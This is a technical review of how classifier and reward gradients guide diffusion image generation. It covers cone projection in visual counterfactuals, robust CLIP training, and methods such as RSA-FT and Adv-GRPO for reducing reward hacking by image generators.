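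Robust classifiers produce visible edits, but they are less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which are usually the ones that need explaining. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) tried to explain an ordinary classifier with the help of a robust one.

### Projecting onto a cone

DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then denoises it with guidance. Because the diffusion model was trained without class labels, the features of the new class have to come from the guidance. One gradient raises the log-probability of the target class, and another keeps the image close to the original. DVCE rescales each gradient to a fixed length before weighting it, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

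With an ordinary classifier, a Swin transformer, this guidance hardly changed the picture. In one example, the classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 99% without any meaningful change to the ladybug. Although the gradient had passed back through the denoiser, the denoiser's Jacobian had not removed enough of the gradient's adversarial part.

DVCE therefore starts from the robust classifier's gradient $w$ and moves it towards the ordinary classifier's gradient $v$. The allowed directions form a cone around $v$, with an angle $\alpha$ of 30°. If $w$ already lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses

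$$P(w) = \langle u,w\rangle\,u, \qquad u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. The vector $u$ has length one and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $w$.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the ordinary gradient is $(1, 5)$ and the robust one is $(1, 0.2)$, so they are 67° apart. Then $u$ is $(0.66, 0.75)$, and the projected gradient is $0.81u$, or $(0.53, 0.61)$. This is a compromise that still points off the manifold, since the normal direction accounts for 56% of its squared length, compared with 96% for the ordinary gradient and 4% for the robust one.

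To first order, the ordinary classifier's score rises if the projected gradient has a positive dot product with $v$. If the two original gradients are an angle $\theta$ apart and $\theta$ is larger than $\alpha$, this product is

$$\langle v, P(w)\rangle = \lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert\,\cos\alpha\,\cos(\theta-\alpha).$$

It is 3.6 in the example. The factor $\cos\alpha$ is positive for any cone angle below 90°. With a 30° cone, a step of fixed length along $u$ raises the ordinary score at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

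The projected gradient lowers the ordinary classifier's score when the two classifiers' gradients differ by more than 120°, because $\cos(\theta-\alpha)$ is then negative, although Augustin and colleagues state that it always raises the score. An exact projection onto the cone would give zero in this case. The gradients should rarely differ this much, since unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

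### The evidence for DVCE

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion, an earlier guidance method, and with sparse counterfactuals, which follow a robust classifier's gradient directly in pixels, with a limit on the total change and no diffusion model. So that unchanged photographs would not get a good FID, they computed it between each group of edited images and real images of the target classes. The unedited photographs scored 41.5 on this measure. Twenty machine-learning researchers also rated a sample of the edits.

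| | DVCE | Sparse counterfactuals | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean confidence in the target class | 93% | 95% | 83% |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Rated as showing meaningful features | 62% | 48% | 39% |
| Rated as realistic | 35% | 25% | 52% |

Blended Diffusion's high realism rating comes partly from failed edits. When it was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it left the image unchanged. As a result, 80% of participants called the image realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla.

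All three methods used a robust classifier in this comparison, so DVCE did not need the cone projection. The table supports guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier, but it does not test the projection.

The evidence for the projection is a set of sample images, in which it produced visible features of the target class with three ordinary classifiers. Augustin and colleagues also varied the cone's angle from 1° to 50°. Edits at 15° or less often lacked features of the target class, while all edits at 30° or more showed them. The projection requires a gradient from a second network, which raised the time for six images from three minutes to five.

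### Which classifier shaped the edit?

A wider cone admits more of the robust gradient, so the features that appear at 30° may come from the robust classifier. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images. The angle was more than 60° in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE almost always had to project. They also show examples in which removing the ordinary classifier made little difference to the edit. They conclude that the edits cannot be attributed to the classifier that DVCE is supposed to explain.

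The angles alone don't prove this. Unrelated gradients would be almost exactly perpendicular, so a pair 70° apart would still have a lot in common. When the gradients are perpendicular, the projected direction is 0.87 times the ordinary direction plus 0.5 times the robust one, so the ordinary classifier contributes three quarters of the step's squared length.

But the ordinary gradient barely changes the image when used alone. The visible edit can therefore come mostly from the robust quarter, while the ordinary three quarters raise the ordinary classifier's score. The guarantee that this score rises would then hold even if the ordinary classifier had almost no influence on what people see.

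Augustin and colleagues provide some evidence, however, that the robust classifier doesn't determine everything about the edits. When they replaced it with each of two others, the edits changed about as little as they did between random seeds. But they show only two starting images, and all three robust classifiers had been fine-tuned in the same way, so their gradients may be similar.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced the ordinary classifier with one with random weights. Its gradient contains no information about the target class, so any recognisable edit has to come from something other than that gradient. They made 300 edits per classifier, each towards a similar class, such as from cheetah to leopard, and used other classifiers to check whether the target class was recognisable. The table gives results from one of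 these held-out classifiers, trained on noisy images.

| Classifier being explained | Its own target rate, without the cone | Its own target rate, with the cone | Held-out target rate, without the cone | Held-out target rate, with the cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | 99% | 6% | 43% |
| ConvNeXt | 83% | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Swin | 71% | 90% | 6% | 45% |
| SimCLR | 57% | 45% | 2% | 17% |
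| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 1% | 22% |

With the cone, the held-out classifier detected the target class in 22% of the edits made for the random network. Without the cone, it did so in only 1%, so the robust classifier accounted for nearly all of these detections. The other held-out classifiers detected the target class in 14% to 23% of the edits made with the cone.

The ordinary classifier also had some influence in this comparison. With the cone, ConvNeXt's edits were recognisable 40% of the time, almost twice as often as the random network's. ConvNeXt's gradient alone achieved only 5%, so the combination worked better than either of these lower results would suggest. The robust classifier alone did best, at 76%.

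The results without the cone measure reward hacking directly. AlexNet assigned 98% of its edits to the target class, but the held-out classifier assigned only 6% to that class. FID did not reveal the problem, because an adversarial edit leaves a photograph looking almost the same. Removing the cone slightly improved FID for AlexNet and Swin and slightly worsened it for ConvNeXt.

Hacking was also more common when the requested change was unreasonable. With the cone, ConvNeXt still assigned 72% of the edits to the target class when the target was distant, such as guacamole for an image of a cheetah, but the held-out classifier's rate fell from 40% to 15%.

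Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove every edit made for the random network but only 5% of those made for ConvNeXt. It also could not show which of the remaining edits had visible features that came from the robust classifier.

The same substitution could happen in reward guidance. Suppose a developer projects a robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around a preference model's unreliable gradient. The preference score would rise and the images might look better, but the visible improvement could come from the robust classifier rather than the preference model. The images might even score higher on a held-out preference model. The developer would have to repeat the run with a random reward, and again with the robust gradient alone, to find out how much the original reward contributed.

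### Retinal images for clinicians

Substitution matters less when both classifiers have learned the same task and the user only needs a correct image. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used the cone projection to add signs of diabetic retinopathy to photographs of healthy retinas and to remove them from diseased ones. They suggest using the images to train clinicians and educate patients. The ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate and the robust one 90.0%. Weighting healthy and diseased images equally widened the gap, to 80.7% against 74.4%.

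Guidance from the ordinary classifier added barely noticeable lesions to healthy retinas, whereas the robust classifier and the cone projection both added clear ones. The ordinary classifier removed lesions about as well as the others. The diffusion model can fill in healthy tissue with little guidance, so the robust gradient seems to matter most when guidance has to add something.

In the first user study, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three images and had to pick the generated one. They found the DVCE images 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the sparse counterfactuals.

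A second study tested whether the lesions were medically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or diseased, and were right for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones. Their judgements were independent of the gradient, but with so few images, the confidence interval for accuracy on edited images runs from about 64% to 88%. The researchers also selected edits that most participants in the first study had taken for real, and some participants had co-written the paper.

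An earlier version of the study, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), reports that penalizing distance from the original image limited the edits. At the chosen penalty strength of 0.5, 14% of the edits from diseased to healthy did not change the classifier's prediction. Reducing the strength to 0.3 lowered this share to 6%. At 0.2, the lesions usually disappeared, but the pattern of blood vessels, which should have stayed the same, changed greatly.

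The method was less convincing on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists picked out generated scans more often than chance in every category, including 66.7% of the time for scans meant to look healthy. Guidance filled the cavities caused by disease with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. If so, a more robust gradient would not have corrected the error.

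Neither user study compared the cone projection with the robust classifier alone. The results suggest that the images illustrate disease realistically, but they do not show that the lesions reflect what the ordinary classifier had learned.

### Avoiding the second classifier

Farid and colleagues replaced the robust classifier with a filter. At each position in the latent, the filter compares the ordinary classifier's gradient with the direction of classifier-free guidance, which is the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label or prompt. It keeps the gradient if the two are within 45° or 50° of each other and sets it to zero otherwise. The filter uses the classifier-free guidance direction only for this comparison, so the diffusion model adds no class guidance.

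The filter is not very strict. Each position in Stable Diffusion's latent has only four numbers, so a random gradient would pass a 50° threshold at about 12% of positions.

They measured realism on ImageNet with a version of FID that gives less credit for leaving the photograph unchanged. Without the filter, their method scored 27.1 and changed the classifier's prediction 98.4% of the time. With the filter and a class-conditional model, it scored 19.3 and changed the prediction 83.1% of the time. DVCE scored 29.0 and changed the prediction 84.0% of the time. The filter may have removed mainly adversarial successes, but they did not check this with a held-out classifier.

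They also report that following the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's latent space, without a diffusion model, produced only imperceptible adversarial changes, so the decoder alone was not enough for the guidance to produce meaningful changes.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) allows changes only within a chosen region and uses a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. It smooths the ordinary classifier's gradient over successive steps and divides it by the length of the first gradient. For edits between zebras and sorrel horses, its best setting changed the classifier's answer 94.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for DVCE, and lowered the same version of FID from 43.9 to 16.2.

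Much of that realism comes from leaving 90% of the picture unchanged. When the edited region covered the whole animal, FID rose to 41.5, though this test used fewer images, which also affects the score. A small region makes an edit easier to interpret, but it could still contain an adversarial pattern.

More recent methods also avoid the robust model. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) identifies the part of the image that matters most for the change of class, prunes the classifier's adversarial gradient, and combines the resulting attack with a latent diffusion model. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of concepts that people can understand. Users switch concepts on or off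 during sampling, so the method needs no gradient from an external classifier. But the method explains its built-in classifier, so a developer who wanted to guide sampling with an existing reward network would still need a way to make that network's gradient usable.

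## Extending robustness to CLIP and to models of human preference

An ImageNet classifier can guide an image only towards one of 1,000 classes. Most users of image generators write prompts instead, and developers also want images that people like. CLIP can score how well an image matches a prompt, using the cosine similarity between its image and text embeddings. The preference rewards PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may well inherit its adversarial weaknesses. A robust CLIP would be a natural first step towards a robust preference reward.

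### Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, plotted the gradient of CLIP's score with respect to the pixels. It looked meaningless and had a blocky pattern, because the encoder divides the image into square patches. Smoothing the encoder with Gaussian noise reduced the blocks but only partly aligned the gradient with the text. They then extended adversarial training from class labels to captions:

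$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 1.5}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(c)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the frozen text encoder and $c$ is the caption of image $x$. Five attack steps make the image match its caption less well, and a training step then restores the match.

The attack limit allows an average change of about one brightness level per pixel value in a 224×224 image. Ganz and Elad kept it small because CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images, and fine-tuning against stronger attacks might have erased much of that knowledge. The fine-tuning ran on eight graphics cards.

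The new gradients showed features that matched the text, so Ganz and Elad tried generating images from the encoder alone. They started from a blurry arrangement of colours and took 1,000 gradient steps towards a caption. At each step, the encoder scored several randomly cropped and altered copies of the image. On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the generated images had an FID of 42.3. DALL-E, a far larger text-to-image model, had a better FID of 27.5.

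The images did better on caption matching than on realism. For 100 captions, a second CLIP model scored them 36.8 on average, compared with 33.4 for images made by using ordinary CLIP to adjust an image generator's latent. However, the second model was trained on the same image collection as the network that Ganz and Elad fine-tuned. Images from robust ImageNet classifiers showed a similar pattern, with a high Inception Score but a poor FID.

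The altered copies were very important. Ganz and Elad tested their effect in CLIPDraw, a program that draws by adjusting curves until CLIP scores the drawing as a good match for the prompt. They made 100 drawings per setting and had two other CLIP models pick each drawing's prompt from the full list of 100. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Guiding encoder | Altered copies | Aesthetic score | Prompt identified by a ConvNeXt CLIP | Prompt identified by a ViT-H/14 CLIP |
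|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without altered copies, ordinary CLIP's drawings were no more recognisable to the other models than random drawings. Robust training helped a great deal, but adding altered copies to ordinary CLIP helped more. Combining the two gave the best results, although on one of the two evaluators, robust training added almost nothing to the benefit of altered copies.

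Some on-manifold reward hacking also remained after robust training. For a prompt about a fiesta, the optimised image contained an attempt to spell "fiesta", and other images contained "town" and "tower". CLIP responds to written words, and lettering is a large, visible change that robustness to small perturbations does not address. The images also tended to look like cartoons.

### Training CLIP against its own images

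As with robust ImageNet classifiers, adversarial training does not cover the images that optimisation reaches from a random start. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) adds a second training task to cover them. Its method, CLIP-JEM, starts from random noise, follows the encoder's gradient towards a caption for 50 steps, and uses the result as a negative example. The encoder learns to score the real image higher than the generated one. If the generated image is unrealistic but has a high score, this training lowers that score.

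The method takes its name from energy-based models, which assign low energy to probable data. Here the energy is the negative cosine similarity, so the model defines

$$p(x,c)\;\propto\;e^{\cos(f_\theta(x),\,g(c))}.$$

Taken literally, this is a poor model of images. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no image could be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as another for the same caption. Almost all pixel arrays look like static, so almost all samples from the distribution would too. CLIP-JEM produces recognizable pictures because it optimizes images for a high score instead of sampling from the distribution. This also helps explain why images generated for the same prompt look alike, a limitation that Ganz and Elad report.

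They compared the two kinds of training on MS-COCO with the same ConvNeXt-Large encoder.

| Training | Altered copies | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only (CLIPAG) | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial only (CLIPAG) | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial and energy-based (CLIP-JEM) | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The extra task cut FID by two thirds when neither encoder used altered copies. A short run with the extra task but without the adversarial task produced nothing meaningful. The largest CLIP-JEM encoder reached an FID of 23.4 after ten days of training on eight GPUs.

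The CLIP score is less informative. The CLIP-JEM encoder with the highest score, 34.5, had the same ViT-B/32 architecture as the evaluator. It also had the worst FID of the four encoders, 68.3, and its images contained grid artifacts.

Ganz and Elad also attacked the score directly. Ordinary CLIP gave successful image edits an average score of 0.303 and pure noise 0.203. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most two brightness levels raised the score of noise to 0.304, slightly above that of the unaltered edits. With CLIP-JEM, the same kind of attack raised the score of noise only from 0.091 to 0.096, far below the 0.202 that CLIP-JEM gave the edits.

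Robust training did not correct all of CLIP's weaknesses. On a benchmark of prompts with several objects, the largest CLIP-JEM encoder averaged 0.400 against 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2, but scored only 0.084 against 0.134 on spatial relationships. Ganz and Elad attribute the low spatial score to CLIP's known weakness at judging where objects are relative to each other.

Ganz and Elad then used CLIP-JEM to guide a frozen diffusion model that had been trained on ImageNet without class labels or captions. They took 25 sampling steps and applied the gradient of the similarity score directly to the clean-image estimate, as Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion does without projection. The sample images follow their prompts, but Ganz and Elad report no scores for them and show no images guided by ordinary CLIP for comparison. The experiment shows that a robust text reward can guide diffusion,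 but it doesn't measure how much reward hacking the robustness prevents.

### The cost in accuracy

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured what robust training adds to CLIP and what it removes. They fine-tuned encoders on ImageNet for two epochs with attacks of up to four brightness levels per pixel value. One method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images with the names of their classes. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimises

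$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\big\lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x)-f_\theta(x+\delta)\big\rVert^2,$$

which keeps the encoding of an attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one.

The main test used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people judged which of two images was more similar to a third. The table gives each encoder's agreement with those judgements and its accuracy as a classifier.

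| ConvNeXt-B encoder | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 67.1% | 56.2% |

Robust training made the encoders better at judging similarity, even on clean images. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses features that have no visible meaning and would otherwise distort the comparison. But the robust encoders lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 11 to 15 on the other datasets. A text reward has to distinguish many kinds of content, so the gain in similarity judgements doesn't show that a robust encoder would make a better one. Of the two training methods, TeCoA kept more accuracy on the ImageNet classes it had trained on, while FARE kept more on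 the other datasets.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring reward hacking. They optimised a nearly grey image until its encoding matched that of a photograph, then measured the similarity between the two images with DINO, a separate image network trained without captions. With ordinary CLIP, the average similarity over 100 photographs was 0.99 when measured with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINO, and the optimised images looked like noise. With the FARE encoder, the averages were 1.00 with FARE and 0.43 with DINO, and the main subjects were recognisable. TeCoA's DINO average was slightly higher, at 0.49.

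So the robust gradient carried over much better to a held-out evaluator, though far from fully. One photograph's encoding is also an easier target than an open-ended preference score. Croce and colleagues mention guiding generative models with robust encoders as future work.

### Flattening an existing preference reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the generator on the reward model. It argues that making a preference model fully robust would be impractical, because robust training needs a more expressive network and more labelled data. Its method, RSA-FT, therefore keeps the existing reward model and changes how the gradient is computed.

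The argument about cost is plausible but not decisive. FARE needs no labels and only modest computation by the standards of large models, and developers could apply it to the CLIP image encoder in both PickScore and HPSv2. The loss of accuracy from robust training may be the greater obstacle. In the test by Hong and colleagues, HPS could barely tell clean images from ones with structural artifacts, so even a small loss could leave it unable to do so.

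RSA-FT replaces the reward at an image with the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\;\approx\; r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\Big)\;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert .$$

The first approximation takes a single step down the reward's gradient. The second shows that this penalises images where the reward is steep. The penalty removes most of the advantage of an image on a narrow spike of high reward, but not of one on a broad plateau.

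RSA-FT can remove adversarial slopes only if they change over a distance of about $\rho$. Suppose the reward's gradient is $(1, 5)$, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, with the second direction leading off the manifold. If the slope of 5 belongs to a narrow spike, the step back may reach a point where the gradient is $(1, 0.2)$. If the gradient is the same everywhere, it is still $(1, 5)$ after the step back.

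That distance was very short in the experiments, where the best of the three values tested was 0.01. If this is an ordinary L2 length, as the formula implies, spreading it evenly over a 512×512 image would change each pixel value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. CLIPAG was trained on smaller images with attacks up to 150 times as long.

RSA-FT also perturbs weights, but they are the weights of the diffusion model, not those of the reward model. One training step works as follows:

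1. Generate an image from random noise and a prompt.
2. Use the reward's gradient with respect to the image to find a small change that lowers the reward.
3. Use its gradient with respect to the diffusion model's weights to find a small weight change that also lowers the reward.
4. Generate the image again with the changed weights, add the image change from step 2, and compute the gradient of the reward.
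5. Apply the resulting update to the original weights.

The weight change favours models whose reward does not depend on very precise weights. It comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that often improves performance on new data.

### Whether the flattened reward reduces hacking

To test whether sharpness is related to hacking, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked how far the reward fell after one step down its gradient. As this drop grew, the two held-out rewards fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. But the model was changing throughout training, so sharpness and hacking could have increased together without one causing the other.

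They then added RSA-FT to four fine-tuning methods that backpropagate the reward, here HPS, into the diffusion model. Each pair in the table gives the score without RSA-FT first, then the score with it. These scores are on DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts.

| Fine-tuning method | HPS v2.1 (optimised) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
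| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 to 26.67 | 20.96 to 21.12 | −0.062 to 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 to 29.59 | 20.98 to 21.51 | −0.033 to 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 to 31.67 | 21.57 to 21.70 | 0.536 to 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 to 31.16 | 21.34 to 21.52 | 0.477 to 0.540 |

DRaFT-LV and AlignProp showed mild hacking, since HPS rose while PickScore fell slightly below its starting value. RSA-FT reversed that fall and raised every other score in the table, including the optimised one, so there was no visible trade-off between reward and robustness.

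The table does not show that RSA-FT reduces hacking at a given level of reward. The held-out scores mostly rise with HPS whether or not the method uses RSA-FT. For example, ReFL without RSA-FT beat AlignProp with it on all three scores. RSA-FT may therefore have helped partly by making the optimisation more effective, especially for AlignProp. A comparison at equal HPS would test whether it also reduces hacking.

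On the larger Stable Diffusion 3, using the HPS test prompts, ReFL raised HPS from 30.48 to 31.22, while the held-out PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.37. With RSA-FT, HPS reached 31.43 and PickScore 22.41, barely above its value before fine-tuning.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports that RSA-FT produced images with fewer malformed bodies and less distorted text. The evidence is selected examples and a 17-person study, which the paper describes as too small for definitive conclusions. RSA-FT had mixed effects on how far the images moved from the original model's, as measured by FID. It lowered FID from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune.

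### Retraining the reward as the generator changes

When the reward model is fixed, the generator can keep finding errors in it for as long as fine-tuning continues. Adv-GRPO, introduced in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), keeps correcting the reward model during fine-tuning. It trains the reward model to score a set of reference images above the generator's current output, while the generator learns to produce images that score higher.

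The generator, Stable Diffusion 3, is trained with reinforcement learning. It makes 16 images for each prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. This training uses the value of the reward but not its gradient.

Mao and colleagues retrain PickScore only when its average score for the generated images is higher than for the references. They treat this as a warning of reward hacking, and fine-tune the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder until it can distinguish the two sets better. The references come from another generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt.

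Fine-tuning against a fixed PickScore with Flow-GRPO, the baseline, raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82. Adv-GRPO achieved 96% of that gain, with a score of 22.78. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, the more common remedy, achieved only an eighth of it, with a score of 21.84.

Twelve evaluators compared images from 100 prompts for each reward setting. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to the baseline's in 70% of comparisons, although the two had almost the same PickScore. A clear preference at nearly equal reward is much stronger evidence of reduced hacking than higher automatic scores. But some of PickScore's bias remained. Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but did worse on image quality.

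Mao and colleagues therefore also tried a reward that doesn't use a preference model. They froze DINOv2 and trained a small classifier on its features to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole image and random patches. With this reward, the generator won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model on aesthetics, and also improved on quality and prompt matching. The generator beat the baseline trained on PickScore in 93.5% of comparisons on quality.

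The same method won more than 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against a model fine-tuned directly on the references, so copying them does not by itself explain the result. But the reward still measures resemblance to the references. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with anime or science-fiction pictures, the generator adopted those styles. The choice of references therefore determines what counts as a good image, and the reward would not penalise any flaws common to Qwen-Image's pictures.

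### What could carry over to guidance

RSA-FT and Adv-GRPO both change the generator's weights, and these experiments did not test either as guidance for a frozen model. The image half of RSA-FT would be easy to adapt. At each sampling step, guidance would compute the reward's gradient at the clean-image estimate, take a small step against that gradient, and use the gradient at the new point instead. This needs a second pass through the reward network but no extra pass through the diffusion model.

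The ablations suggest that the image change could be useful alone. For DRaFT-LV on the HPS test prompts, it raised PickScore from 20.67 to 20.82, compared with 20.91 for the full method. For DRTune, however, it lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, so the benefit is not reliable even in fine-tuning. Guidance would add another difficulty because the estimates at its early steps are blurred. The weight half of the method has no direct equivalent in guidance.

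Adv-GRPO's reinforcement learning does not carry over either, but developers could retrain a reward on guided samples and then use it to guide new ones. The result is uncertain because Adv-GRPO's generator never followed PickScore's gradient, so retraining on its images may leave adversarial directions that only following the gradient would reveal. CLIP-JEM addresses this more directly because it creates its negative examples by following the encoder's gradient. Developers could also use Adv-GRPO's warning signal without retraining, by weakening guidance once samples score higher than good reference images for the same prompt. Some of those samples might really be better than the references, so developers would need to check the signal against people's judgements.

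None of these papers guides a frozen diffusion model with an adversarially trained model of human preference. CLIP-JEM comes closest, but its reward measures how well an image matches a prompt, and it shows sample images from guidance without scoring them. One could test this directly by guiding the same diffusion model with an ordinary PickScore and a robust one at several guidance strengths, then asking people to compare images at equal held-out reward.

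## Augmenting the image and combining several rewards

Adversarial training can improve a reward's gradient, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the network less accurate. Averaging gradients takes less computation and needs no training. A developer can average one reward's gradient over several altered copies of the image, or average the gradients of several existing rewards. Both methods help only if the errors differ from one gradient to the next while the useful part stays the same.

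### A low loss on the wrong picture

Shen and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. The loss oscillated at first, then fell quickly to the level of real indigo bird photographs. In one of their two examples, the loss fell just as low even though the finished picture contained no indigo bird.

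They also prove that guidance lowers the loss late in sampling. Under their assumptions, each gradient step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)$. This eigenvalue is the variance of the possible clean images in the direction where they vary least. If the clean images lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the pixel space, the eigenvalue is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any decrease. The recorded losses are therefore better evidence of a decrease than the proof is.

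### What smoothing guarantees

Averaging over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ limits the slope of a loss that never exceeds $C$ to about $0.8\,C/\sigma_t$, by the bound given earlier. It also removes fine ripples almost entirely. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 multiplies the height of the earlier ripple, $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$, by $e^{-50}$.

However, the bound does not rule out adversarial examples. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, changing every value in a 256×256 colour image by one brightness level moves the image a distance of about 3.5. Even at the heaviest noise, $\sigma_t = 1$, the bound allows this change to alter the loss by up to $2.8\,C$, which is more than the loss's whole range. The bound also applies only to losses with an upper limit, such as one based on CLIP's cosine similarity, and not to a classifier's usual cross-entropy loss.

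Smoothing is also hard to compute because pixel noise varies in 196,608 directions. Shen and colleagues argue that estimating the average well would take an impractically large number of noisy copies, so they replace the noise with changes that photographs ordinarily undergo.

### Ten altered copies

One guidance step with random augmentation works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary DDIM step and compute the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
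2. Make ten altered copies of the estimate using random shifts, resizing, colour changes and cutouts, which blank out part of the picture.
3. Compute the loss on each copy and average the ten gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the guidance strength and subtract it from the result of the ordinary step.

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of alterations and $\ell$ the loss, the averaged gradient is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} \nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(T(\hat{x}_0(x_t))\big).$$

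Each alteration is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through it to the original pixels. Moving the image a few pixels will often stop a speckle pattern from fooling the network, while a bird's head remains recognizable. If the accidental parts of the ten gradients are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gradient $(1, 5)$ would become about $(1, 1.6)$, and the off-manifold share of its squared length would fall from 96% to 71%.

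Shen and colleagues prove that augmentation smooths the loss, but only for random perturbations that are added to the image and have a smooth density over all pixel arrays. The augmentations they use, such as shifts and colour changes, change the pixels in ways that depend on the image, and together they cover only a few directions in pixel space. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the case for augmentation depends on experiments.

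Augmentation adds little computation because all the copies come from the same clean-image estimate, so only the reward network has to process them separately. On an ImageNet diffusion model guided by CLIP, a step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 with ten copies (less than 6% longer) and 0.625 with thirty. These percentage increases would be higher with a larger reward network.

### The effect of augmentation alone

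To isolate the effect of augmentation, Shen and colleagues guided image generation with a ResNet-50 and scored the images with an adversarially robust version of the same network. The table gives averages over 1,000 images.

| Images guided by | Loss on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss on the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with augmentation | 5.91 | 5.98 |
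| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| None (real photographs) | 5.91 | 5.93 |

Without augmentation, the guided images matched real photographs on the guiding network but not on the held-out network. Augmentation removed about 80% of the gap on the held-out network and left the guiding loss unchanged.

The losses are surprisingly high, since a classifier that is confident and correct normally has a loss near zero. They would make sense if the calculation converted the network's outputs to probabilities twice. With 1,000 classes, the loss would then range from 5.91 at full confidence in the target class to 6.91 at zero confidence. If so, the robust network's average confidence in the target class would have been about 74% without augmentation, 93% with it and 98% for real photographs.

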